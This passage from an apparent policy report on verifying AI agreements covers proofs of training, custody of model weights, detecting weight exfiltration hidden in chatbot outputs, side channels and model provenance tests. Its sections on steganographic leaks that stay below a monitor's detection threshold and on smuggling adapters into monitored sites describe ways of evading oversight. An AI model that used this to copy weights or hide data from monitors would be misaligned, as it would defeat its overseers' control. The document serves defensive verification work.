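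The records come from a program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for their main purpose, a public leaderboard of research results. But a state could assign a team of engineers to reverse-engineer the program, so in an agreement between rivals the program would at least have to run on hardware that the verifier controls.

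### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that it carried out each training step correctly without revealing the weights or data. Unlike a proof of inference, it would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimiser's update, for what may be thousands of steps that each depend on the one before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls proving training "substantially harder" for these reasons.

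Garg and colleagues formulated the idea in 2023 and tested it on logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. In 2024, a system called Kaizen proved training steps for an image classifier with about 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Kaizen's proving time as about 15 minutes per step. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, for a model 7,000 times smaller than the one in the example.

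So far, training has been proved correct only for models with up to 13 billion weights, and only for adapter training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove that one training step for OPT-13B was done correctly. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights and batches were similar, proving 1,000 steps for the example model would take one A100 about 16 days. That would be tolerable for an occasional update, particularly if many chips could share the work.

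VeriLoRA proves a whole-number version of the calculation, as most proofs of inference do. A developer using such a proof for training would also have to train in whole-number arithmetic. Otherwise, the proof would describe a training run that did not take place.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves how well the finished model scores on a test instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to the test. The amount of computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. In their experiments, proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Under an agreement, a developer could use this method to show, without revealing the weights, that an updated model still refuses dangerous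 requests. The method doesn't show which data the developer used, so it can't enforce rules about how the model is trained.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

Earlier estimates suggested that proving a leading model's training would multiply the cost of that training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the developer can run the training normally and prove only small, randomly chosen parts of it. They think this would add 2–10% to the cost and that a usable proof of concept could be ready in about three years.

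Their design has several parts:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the initial weights, the data and a precise description of one training step.
2. To tie this commitment to a real calculation, the verifier picks some of the data at random, and the developer trains on it for one step and proves the result.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
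4. The developer keeps recent copies of the weights. For a model with 405 billion weights, 100 copies take up 81 TB.
5. The verifier picks a step, a part of the model and some random positions in the results.
6. The developer repeats that part of the step and proves that the numbers at those positions match both the hashes and the declared calculation.

The proof covers the chips' own arithmetic, including the rounding. It represents each multiplication and addition with about 90 small equations. Checking every equation would be impractical for a model this size, so the verifier samples 4,605 positions in each large set of results. If at least 1% of the results in a set are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most about 10^-20.

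The same proofs can include running totals. For instance, a developer might promise at the start to use no more than 10^25 operations, and each proof would add to the count and show that the total was still within the limit.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a training budget of $100 million. Making the training exactly repeatable would cost $1.6–8.2 million, and the hashing would cost $0.5–1.5 million. Proving one operation would take 1,024 GPUs about 20 seconds and cost $12. Proving a complete training step would take the same GPUs seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proofs for 10,000 of the cheapest checks, ten complete steps and several hundred checks of intermediate size would cost about $326,000 in total.

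Most of these figures are estimates for a system that does not yet exist. The slowdown from repeatability is a measurement, but on a 7-billion-weight model. The paper concedes that its assumed proving speed may be optimistic and that the number of equations per operation could be anywhere from 50 to 150. It lists 13 open problems:

- Proof methods: finding a shortcut for checking large multiplications despite rounding, reducing the number of equations per operation, and proving a complete backward pass.
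- Repeatable training: making the attention calculation repeatable with less than 5% overhead, and describing the arithmetic of different makers' chips.
- Hardware: building an open network tap that can hash 400 gigabits a second, matching the traffic it sees to the numbers in the model, observing traffic inside a server, and telling chip faults from sabotage.
- Other kinds of training: covering mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, and runs spread over several data centres.
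- Tools: translating developers' ordinary training code into the description to which they commit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass the greatest risk to their protocol. They say that nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in ordinary chip arithmetic, even for a model with only a million weights. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the whole protocol.

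Chip faults are a bigger problem for larger runs. Faults that silently corrupt a result occur about once in 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of ten million GPU-hours would have between 100 and 1,000 of them, and a cheat could try to disguise a breach as one more. The three-hour example update has at most a 0.03% chance of such a fault, which makes it a weak explanation for a failed replay.

In other respects, the design suits small updates badly. The example adapter can be trained inside a single server, where the network taps can't observe it. A sample meant to detect errors in 1% of the numbers could also miss a much narrower change. And many updates use reinforcement learning, which the design doesn't yet cover. To cover it, the transcript would have to include the model's own attempts, the random numbers used to generate them and the scoring method. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest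 starting with tasks such as maths and coding, where a fixed program can do the scoring. If another trained model does the scoring, that model needs its own transcript.

For small supervised updates, full replay in a sealed room is better than proofs because it takes little compute, works with existing chips, and checks every number. Proofs take more compute, but they would be worth using if the parties could not agree on a room, or if replaying a very large update took too many machines.

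### What a valid transcript leaves open

Training can produce a harmful model even if the transcript is correct in every detail. Replay establishes that the developer used the approved data, but not that the data should have been approved. A developer could deliberately choose data with harmful side effects, such as the insecure code mentioned earlier, which reviewers might mistake for ordinary programming exercises.

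The parties can screen the data automatically. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a design in which the developer could prove that a public classifier flags less than a set share of the data. But the classifier can only flag what its designers thought to look for, and the sample may miss a few rare examples. The updated model therefore needs its own safety tests before it goes on the approved list.

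A developer could also exploit the random numbers used in training, which determine the order of the data, among other things. Different orders produce different models, so the developer could run the permitted update 50 times and submit the version it liked best, with a valid transcript. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple networks, tampering with these numbers can plant an undetectable back door. The two sides should therefore generate the random seed together, after the developer has committed to the data and code, and the seed should fix the order of the data. A run with a different seed or data order would then fail the replay.

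These checks do not reveal a second update that starts from the same weights. A developer could complete the permitted run, pass every check and register the result while another team trained a copy of the original model on forbidden data. The permitted run's transcript would be the same whether or not the second run took place. Checks on declared computers might detect the second run, though the previous section showed how easily they miss a run of three GPU-hours. If the second run used undeclared computers, the verifier would have to find those computers or the copy.

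## Accounting for every copy of the weights

A secret second update requires a copy of the starting weights and a computer that nobody inspects. The copy is harder to find than the computer, because writing 140 GB to a fast portable drive takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, and the original weights still pass every check.

### Why counting works for uranium and not for files

Arms inspectors can count warheads and weigh nuclear material. If a store held 100 kilograms of enriched uranium in January and holds 90 in June, the inspector can ask where the other ten went. If a state moves a warhead to a secret bunker, the warhead will be missing from the bunker where it was kept before. Building a replacement takes special materials and large plants, which inspectors can watch.

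Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterward. The verifier could try to count the copies instead, but the number at a working site is large and always changing, so one extra copy would not stand out. If each server with eight H100s holds one copy of the example model, a site with 10,000 of these GPUs holds 1,250 copies, and there are more on disks and in backups. Servers also load a fresh copy whenever they restart.

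### Locking up the known copies

The parties can start by agreeing that the weights may exist only at a few declared sites. This helps against thieves and dishonest employees, because there are fewer sites to guard and fewer people with access. It also helps a little against the owner. Someone still has to find an undeclared copy, but its existence is a breach in itself, so the verifier does not have to show that anyone altered it.

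Encryption can tie the weights to particular machines. The owner stores them only in encrypted form, and a server that needs to run the model sends an attestation to a key service. The service checks that the chip and its software are on an agreed list, then sends the key in a form that only that chip can read. Someone who steals a disk or backup then can't read the weights. But an owner who had the weights in readable form when training finished could have kept a copy. Encryption restricts the owner only if the training itself ran on protected machines that encrypted the weights before anyone could read them, and only if those machines can resist attacks by an owner with physical access to them.

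The parties can also divide custody of the key. Suppose that the key is the number 7. The machine that generates it picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three keyholders the values of 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two keyholders can draw the line through their points and read off its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. A single point fits every possible key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share reveals nothing at all.)

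If the prover, the verifier and a neutral state each hold one share of the decryption key, the prover cannot unlock the weights alone, and the verifier cannot shut down the prover's service by refusing to cooperate. Divided custody protects well against a lone insider. It also restrains the model's owner if the model has been under joint custody since its creation, but only until a server decrypts the weights, which puts the complete model in the memory of a machine the owner controls.

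Each time the keyholders release the key, they can add an entry to a log that both sides keep. If 1,250 servers restart once a month, the log should gain about 1,250 entries a month, and an entry for a machine that nobody can locate needs explaining. The log would expose an employee or owner who used the official key to load the model somewhere for private use. It would not reveal copies that never needed the key.

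### Security levels designed for thieves

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND, a US research institute. In a 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that each could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easy
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations
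- SL5: most of those organisations' top-priority operations

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-authored the report. It also estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

The top level, SL5, is still being developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns it into requirements for data centres, is a first revision from 2026, so a laboratory that claimed SL5 today could not point to a long-established test. Laboratories also use their own scales. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was activating its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, but the number referred to the company's own policy, and a rival government could not infer a RAND level from it.

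Even an independently confirmed SL5 would not show that the owner had accounted for every copy under an agreement, because RAND's scale covers only attackers the owner wants to keep out. An owner can make a secret copy without breaking in. Excellent security might even make that copy harder to find, since the guards and locked rooms that stop foreign spies also stop inspectors.

The two aims overlap in one place, because a thief and a cheating owner both need to get the weights out of a declared site. A limit on outgoing data therefore hinders both, provided that the owner does not control it.

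### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A site that serves customers has to send out text, and text can carry hidden data. A chatbot usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and whoever controls the server can use that choice to encode part of a secret file. The answers still read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer can collect them and reassemble the file. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography.

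Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defence based on the re-computation described earlier:

1. A separate server, through which all traffic passes, logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server re-computes a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It scores each token with a version of DiFR, described earlier, which estimates how likely an honest server was to produce it.
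4. It labels a likely token safe. An unlikely token is suspicious if it was among the model's top few candidates and dangerous if it was not.

Once the seed is known, usually only one token is plausible at each point, and a sender with only one permitted choice cannot convey anything. If the check would accept any of *n* tokens at some position, that position can carry at most

log₂ *n*

bits of hidden data. One acceptable token gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, and eight give 3. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. If there are two candidates in each of those cases, the average is 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for a token that the sender can choose freely.

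The method was tested on four openly released models, with 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out a terabyte a day would take about a day without the check and more than 200 days with it. For the smaller example model, the time at the same site would rise from about three and a half hours to 28 days.

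The bound covers any way of encoding the data, so the defender does not have to guess the thief's method. A thief who exceeds the limit risks detection, while staying under it may take so long that the model is out of date by the time the last piece arrives.

However, it depends on some demanding assumptions. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log and the verification server can be trusted, that nobody can predict which answers will be checked, and that the data has no other way out. A company defending itself against a thief can try to meet these conditions. Under an agreement, the suspect owns the building, so the parties would need something like the network taps and sealed room described earlier.

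### When to sound the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues do not specify how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm, and the threshold is difficult to choose. Their abstract gives a false-positive rate of under 1%, while their list of contributions gives 0.01%. If false positives occur independently across tokens, an honest 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing at least one at a rate of 0.01%, and over a 99% chance at a rate of 1%.

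*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. Over runs of 250 answers, this rule flagged at least 98% of honest runs on every model. It also missed every attack by a sender who did not know the seed, because that sender's tokens were always among the model's top candidates and so counted only as suspicious, not dangerous.

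They replaced the rule with a running score that builds up evidence over many answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. The score starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 2.8 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after an answer without one. For honest traffic the average factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

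so the score has no tendency to grow. If a thief causes a mismatch in every answer, it passes 200 after six answers. A theorem from 1939 guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring goes on. With an allowance for errors in measuring the honest rate, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during that measurement.

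The new test caught every attack by a sender without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A sender who knows the seed can restrict the hidden data to near-ties, where honest servers also produce mismatches. Against such a sender, the test caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token in every run on Qwen3-32B, but it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are more common. The runs lasted only 250 answers, and a real theft would need far more, so longer monitoring might catch some of these leaks. But a leak that closely resembles the model's ordinary errors may never raise the score.

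Leaking the 140 GB model at 0.03 bits per token would require about 37 trillion tokens, which a service producing 100 billion tokens a day would take about a year to generate. The 131 MB adapter would require about 35 billion tokens, or a little over eight hours of output. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such limits can slow the theft of a whole model but cannot protect small secrets.

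### Thirty-five years to leave, twelve days to arrive

Data may also leave by routes other than the monitored cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines whether a verifier could limit these leaks even when a state owns the site and has tampered with the equipment. It proposes tolerating leaks of a few kilobits a second, because blocking everything would be far more expensive. Shielding, sensors, guards and surprise inspections would keep leaks to that rate, with parts that cost less than 1% as much as the computers they surround. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and no one has tried the full design on a real site. The paper also leaves open whether inspectors who take a server apart would find something a state has hidden deep inside it.

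If the defences limit leakage to 1,000 bits a second, sending out the example model's 1.12 × 10^12 bits would take 1.12 × 10^9 seconds, or about 35 years. Sending out the rank-16 adapter would take only the 12 days calculated earlier.

| What moves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 5 kilobits a second | At 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 16-bit | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 7 years | 35 years |
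| Example model, 4-bit | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 1.8 years | 9 years |
| Rank-16 adapter | 131 MB | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 days | 12 days |
| Text for the fine-tuning run | 21 MB | 0.02 seconds | 9 hours | 2 days |
| Adapter with 13 trained numbers | 26 bytes | Instant | 0.04 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

A limit under which copying the weights out would take decades therefore still allows a change to them to be sent in within two weeks. Someone with a copy elsewhere could train an adapter on it and send only the adapter to the declared site, where thousands of chips already hold the main weights.

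A weekly wipe would interrupt that transfer. But a one-kilobit-per-second link can carry about 76 MB in seven days, so an adapter of half the rank, which takes up 65.5 MB, would arrive in about six days.

Incoming data is also harder to check than outgoing data. A verifier can re-compute an answer from the prompt, the seed and the weights, but it has no way to re-compute what a customer typed. Changes to the weights could therefore arrive over the monitored cable inside ordinary-looking prompts, at far more than one kilobit a second. To keep the site from using them, the verifier has to replay answers and inspect memory to check what the site's computers are running.

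### Deletion, and the copy made before the agreement

An agreement may require the owner to destroy surplus copies, for example when it closes a site or withdraws a dangerous version. A verified wipe can show that a machine no longer holds the weights. This prevents the machine's next holder from obtaining them, and wiping can also remove forgotten backups if the parties can find them. It can't show whether there are copies elsewhere, such as on a drive in somebody's safe.

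An owner that deleted every copy might still be able to recreate the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind AI systems is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. But retraining a large model from scratch would take a lot of computing, which is easier to notice than a drive holding a copy of the weights.

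None of these controls catches a copy made before they took effect. If the owner copied the weights a week earlier, the export limit came too late to prevent it, the key log has no record of it, and the copy matches the registered root. States negotiate for months or years, so an owner that expects an agreement has plenty of time to make a copy.

No later inspection can prove that nobody hid a copy of the weights before the agreement. The parties could make such copies matter less by placing new models under joint custody from the first day of training, so that no readable copy ever exists outside the declared sites. A copy hidden before the agreement would then be of an older model, and would lose much of its value if newer approved models overtook it. Old copies do the most damage under a long freeze on existing models, because a hidden copy stays as good as anything in lawful use.

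An amnesty might also help. If each side could report forgotten or secret copies without penalty during the first six months, officials who inherited such a copy would have a reason to report it, although a government that intends to cheat would still stay silent.

### Declarations, records and informants

An initial declaration would list the sites, the chips, the known copies and backups, and the people who have had access to them. If the owner left something out, the declaration would contain a specific false statement that a single discovery could expose. Inspectors could check the declaration against records from before the agreement, such as backup logs, storage purchases, and lists of who opened which files. The parties could commit to hashes of these records at the start of negotiations, so that neither side can rewrite them later to fit its declaration.

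Records work best for chips because chips, like uranium and unlike files, can't be copied in a few minutes. The number that the factories made should therefore roughly equal the number that the parties can find plus the number that have broken. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how inspectors might find them. Most AI chips are in giant data centres that each use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC.

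Public information alone is much weaker. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 large AI systems and estimated that this covered only 10–20% of what exists. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but they might also miss a small site. One server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, no more than a few electric ovens, and fits in an office cupboard.

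Informants can report copies of the weights that satellites cannot detect. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will fill other channels with noise and disinformation. The CIA has an interest in this conclusion because it runs human sources, but the argument is plausible here, since people have to make and use any hidden copy.

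The value of informants depends on how many people share the secret. If each person has a 1% chance per year of telling the other side, someone on a hidden project of 1,000 people will almost certainly talk within a year. The chance is about 40% with 50 people and 2% with two. Informants are therefore much more likely to expose the building of a secret data centre, which takes hundreds or thousands of people, than the copying and fine-tuning of a model's weights, which may take two.

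### AI 2040's estimate of hidden computing

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project, is the most detailed public attempt to quantify undeclared computing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July and its central proposal, to slow AI research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The recommended course, Plan A, starts with a verified deal between the United States and China.

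According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* similarly estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

A secret project would use computing power that remains unaccounted for. Readers discussing AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, quote the scenario's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal. This is an 80% interval, which leaves an estimated one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines this unit as computing power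 expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently but never obtains unambiguous evidence of a violation. According to a reply in the same discussion, the 1.5 million figure is from before any allowance for detection, which is hard to reconcile with that last assumption. The estimate also covers only Chinese cheating, and China would presumably want the equivalent number for the United States. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

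A rough figure may be enough for the scenario's purpose. Plan A lets lawful projects keep growing under supervision, and it expects a hidden project to fall behind because it has much less computing power. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing slows an AI-driven surge in progress about sixfold. This reasoning is weaker for a freeze, because a hidden project can slowly overtake lawful projects that stand still.

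The estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents that could stay hidden would be more than enough for fine-tuning. The example run takes three H100-hours, and those chips would supply 36 million H100-hours a day, enough for 12 million such runs. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high and only 1,500 chips stayed hidden, they would fill 187 eight-chip servers, each of which could complete the run in about 23 minutes.

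The two governments would have to account for practically every server to rule out the run. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. An eight-chip server is 0.000004% of that, while the searches are expected to miss around 1%.

A single hidden server could not serve the altered model to many people. Serving many people would take far more chips, along with more electricity, more purchases and more people who know, so tracing chips can at least limit how widely a hidden copy is used.

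## Released weights: tracing altered copies and making alteration harder

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can control the copies, because anyone can download, fine-tune and share them. A verifier may also find a suspect model outside the declared sites, perhaps on a seized server or behind a website. In both cases, the verifier needs to know whether the model descends from the registered one, which it cannot tell from a hash. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, called provenance tests. Others have tried to make released weights harder to alter, which would leave fewer altered copies to trace.

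### Comparing the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. A fine-tuned copy shares its parent's random start, while a separately trained model has its own. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random numbers.

Their main test uses the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of small calculations inside each layer. The order is arbitrary. If a developer swapped unit 3 with unit 800, along with all their connections, the model would give the same answers. Two separately trained models therefore have no reason to do similar work in the same position, but a fine-tuned copy normally keeps every unit where its parent had it. The test works as follows:

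1. In each layer, a program compares the weights of every hidden unit in one model with those of every unit in the other.
2. It pairs the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It calculates how closely the pairing follows the original order:

*r* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*h* × (*h*² − 1))

4. It converts *r* into a p-value, the probability of at least this close a match between independent models, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

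Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, each *d* is zero and *r* is 1. Between independent models, every way of pairing the units is equally likely, so even with ten units a perfect match would happen by chance once in 3.6 million times.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 openly released models that share the design of Llama-7B. They identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store (below about 10^-308). Unrelated pairs gave unremarkable values, such as 0.25 and 0.60. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 75,000 times as many as in the example fine-tuning run. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data with the same design but different random starts, and the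 test correctly treated them as independent.

Someone who wants to hide a copy's origin could shuffle its hidden units, which defeats this test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that still works after shuffling. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. The test pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, first by the numbers that one set of weights produces and then by the numbers that the other set produces. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, because shuffling moves both of a unit's sets of weights together.

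This version gives no exact p-value, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, and its results for every related pair were almost zero. Those stayed near zero when the researchers replaced one layer's hidden units with a larger set trained from scratch, which they tried in each of the 32 layers in turn. The second test also works on pruned models, and it identified which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B.

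A positive result shows only that two models are related, since the tests cannot tell whether one was derived from the other or both from a third. If the registered model was itself built from an openly released one, a stranger's lawful fine-tune of that open model would also test positive. The tests also treat a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights, even if it was trained entirely on the registered model's outputs.

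Other ways of comparing weights vary in how well they work after heavy retraining. In *SELF* (2025), the model furthest from its parent was Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on code at industrial scale, but it was still closer to the parent than any unrelated model was. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the scores of two existing methods dropped clearly for some extensively fine-tuned models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports the opposite problem with a method called PDF, which gives high scores even to models of independent origin.

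### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei openly released the language model Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by its competitor Alibaba. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the group suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and then continues training it.

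For each layer, they measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each of the four attention matrices. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer, and they calculated the correlation between two models' curves. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common origin also had very similar curves, including a smaller Qwen model and the model Alibaba made by upcycling it.

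The accusers also cited a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team that they had found in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (TMTPost, 2025). Huawei replied that it had developed Pangu itself and had not based it on further training of another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It also said that it had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The group's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

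The copyright notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a company can lawfully reuse another's code and still train its own model. The correlation of 0.927 is stronger evidence against Huawei, but Yoon and colleagues did not calculate how often independent models would correlate that closely. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two unrelated models could match fairly well by chance. The researchers also found correlations of up to 0.9 between models in the Qwen family.

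This evidence would justify an investigation, but not a finding that Huawei had copied the model. A test with a clear null hypothesis, like that of Zhu and colleagues, would be more convincing, and could be run because both models' weights are public. Huawei could also refute the charge with a training transcript that starts from random weights. Under an agreement, a developer that had committed to such a transcript during training would have a much better defence than a press statement.

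### When only the answers are available

If the suspect model is behind a website, the verifier can see only the model's outputs. The tests described earlier for running models check whether two models are identical, but a provenance test has to detect that two models are related even if one has been altered.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model is derived from another by comparing their outputs, using unrelated models to establish how much similarity is normal. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the models that the test flagged as derivatives were correctly identified, and it found 80–90% of all derivatives. That may be accurate enough for deciding what to investigate, but up to one accusation in ten would be false.

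*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more rigorous test. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and the developer normally shuffles the text into a random order before training. If a suspect model predicts the registered model's late training passages slightly better than its early ones, it very probably descends from that model, because an independent model's predictions would be unrelated to the order.

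The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the random order of the training passages. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the passages' positions in that order and the probabilities the suspect assigns to them. To reduce noise, the tester can first divide each probability by the probability an unrelated model assigns to the same passage.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the tester can use a great many passages. With *n* passages, luck alone typically produces a correlation of about

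1 / √*n*

or 0.001 for a million passages. A correlation of 0.01 would then be ten times the typical size, and the chance of getting one that large from an independent model is about 10^-23.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 publicly available derivatives of models with 1 to 12 billion weights, including some made by averaging several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. The three models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. One model still had a p-value below 10^-4 after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, but the test then needed 256 million tokens of queries, which the owner of a suspect website might notice or block.

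To use this test under an agreement, the verifier needs the registered model's training order, and many developers will not want to disclose their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The developer should commit to the full order when it registers the model. Otherwise, it could later invent an order that fits whichever model it wanted to claim was derived from its own.

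Sometimes the verifier cannot query the suspect model and has only text from it. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose repeating the end of the original model's training several times with the data in different orders. If the text is more likely under the original model than under these near-copies, the original or a derivative probably produced it. In small experiments, a few hundred tokens were enough. But for each near-copy, repeating even 1% of the example model's training would take about 44,000 H100-hours, or about $88,000 at $2 an hour.

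### Relatives, lookalikes and students

Quicker tests on outputs are easier to fool. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from how often they give each possible one-token answer. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, its test rejects 7.3% of genuine matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones.

The paper's most striking match is Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its answers were as close to those of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as two samples from a single model usually are. *Forty Questions* (2026) found the same match with different questions, but notes that similar answers do not prove that one model is derived from the other. Writer's service appears to add its own text to each request, which may affect the answers. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5.

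The same method missed a publicly documented relationship. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the test placed it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Nvidia's heavy further training had apparently overwritten the family resemblance that the test relies on.

Finding the right family is generally easier than finding the right parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) measured how models' choices on multiple-choice questions shift when the wording changes slightly. This method ranked the documented parent first in all 22 cases. But when a true parent was compared with another member of the same family, the parent scored higher only about 90% of the time. *TokenPrint* (2026) examined five models that had started from known weights and were then trained on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The true starting model ranked first in one case and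 second in the other four, behind a close relative from the same developer.

These results come mostly from models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. *Stemma* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect the test questions or alter its answers to them. A state hiding a breach would probably try both, so failing to find a match would be only weak evidence that the state had complied.

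Pure distillation is harder still to detect. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls this "quite difficult" when the tester has only the finished student. Detection is easier if the tester also has an earlier version of the student, because it can then check whether the student's writing has become more like a particular teacher's. If a party has to register each of its models, the verifier would already have what it needs for this comparison.

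### Planted fingerprints

The developer can also plant a fingerprint in the model before release to make copies traceable. Usually, the developer trains the model to give a secret answer to a secret question, such as a meaningless phrase in reply to a string of random words. If a suspect model gives that answer, it is almost certainly a copy or a derivative. The test takes seconds and doesn't require access to the weights.

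Planting a fingerprint changes the weights, so the developer has to do it before registering the model. The verifier should hold commitments to the questions and answers. Otherwise a dishonest developer could choose a question afterwards, or claim that an odd answer from a rival's model was the secret one. Each question stops being secret once someone uses it in public, so the developer should plant several.

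Older fingerprints often do not survive ordinary changes to the model:

- Fine-tuning: In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two earlier schemes worked in only 0–40% of tests after fine-tuning on everyday conversations. The paper's own scheme worked every time.
- Pruning: The fingerprint in *EverTracer* (2025) succeeded less than 30% of the time after three of the four kinds of pruning tested, even though these removed only 5–20% of the model. A statistical score could still tell marked from unmarked cases, but only slightly better than 74% of the time in the worst case.
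- Merging: In *CTCC* (2025), an established fingerprint held up fairly well when someone simply added together the changes from two models. It failed when the merging method first discarded small or conflicting changes.

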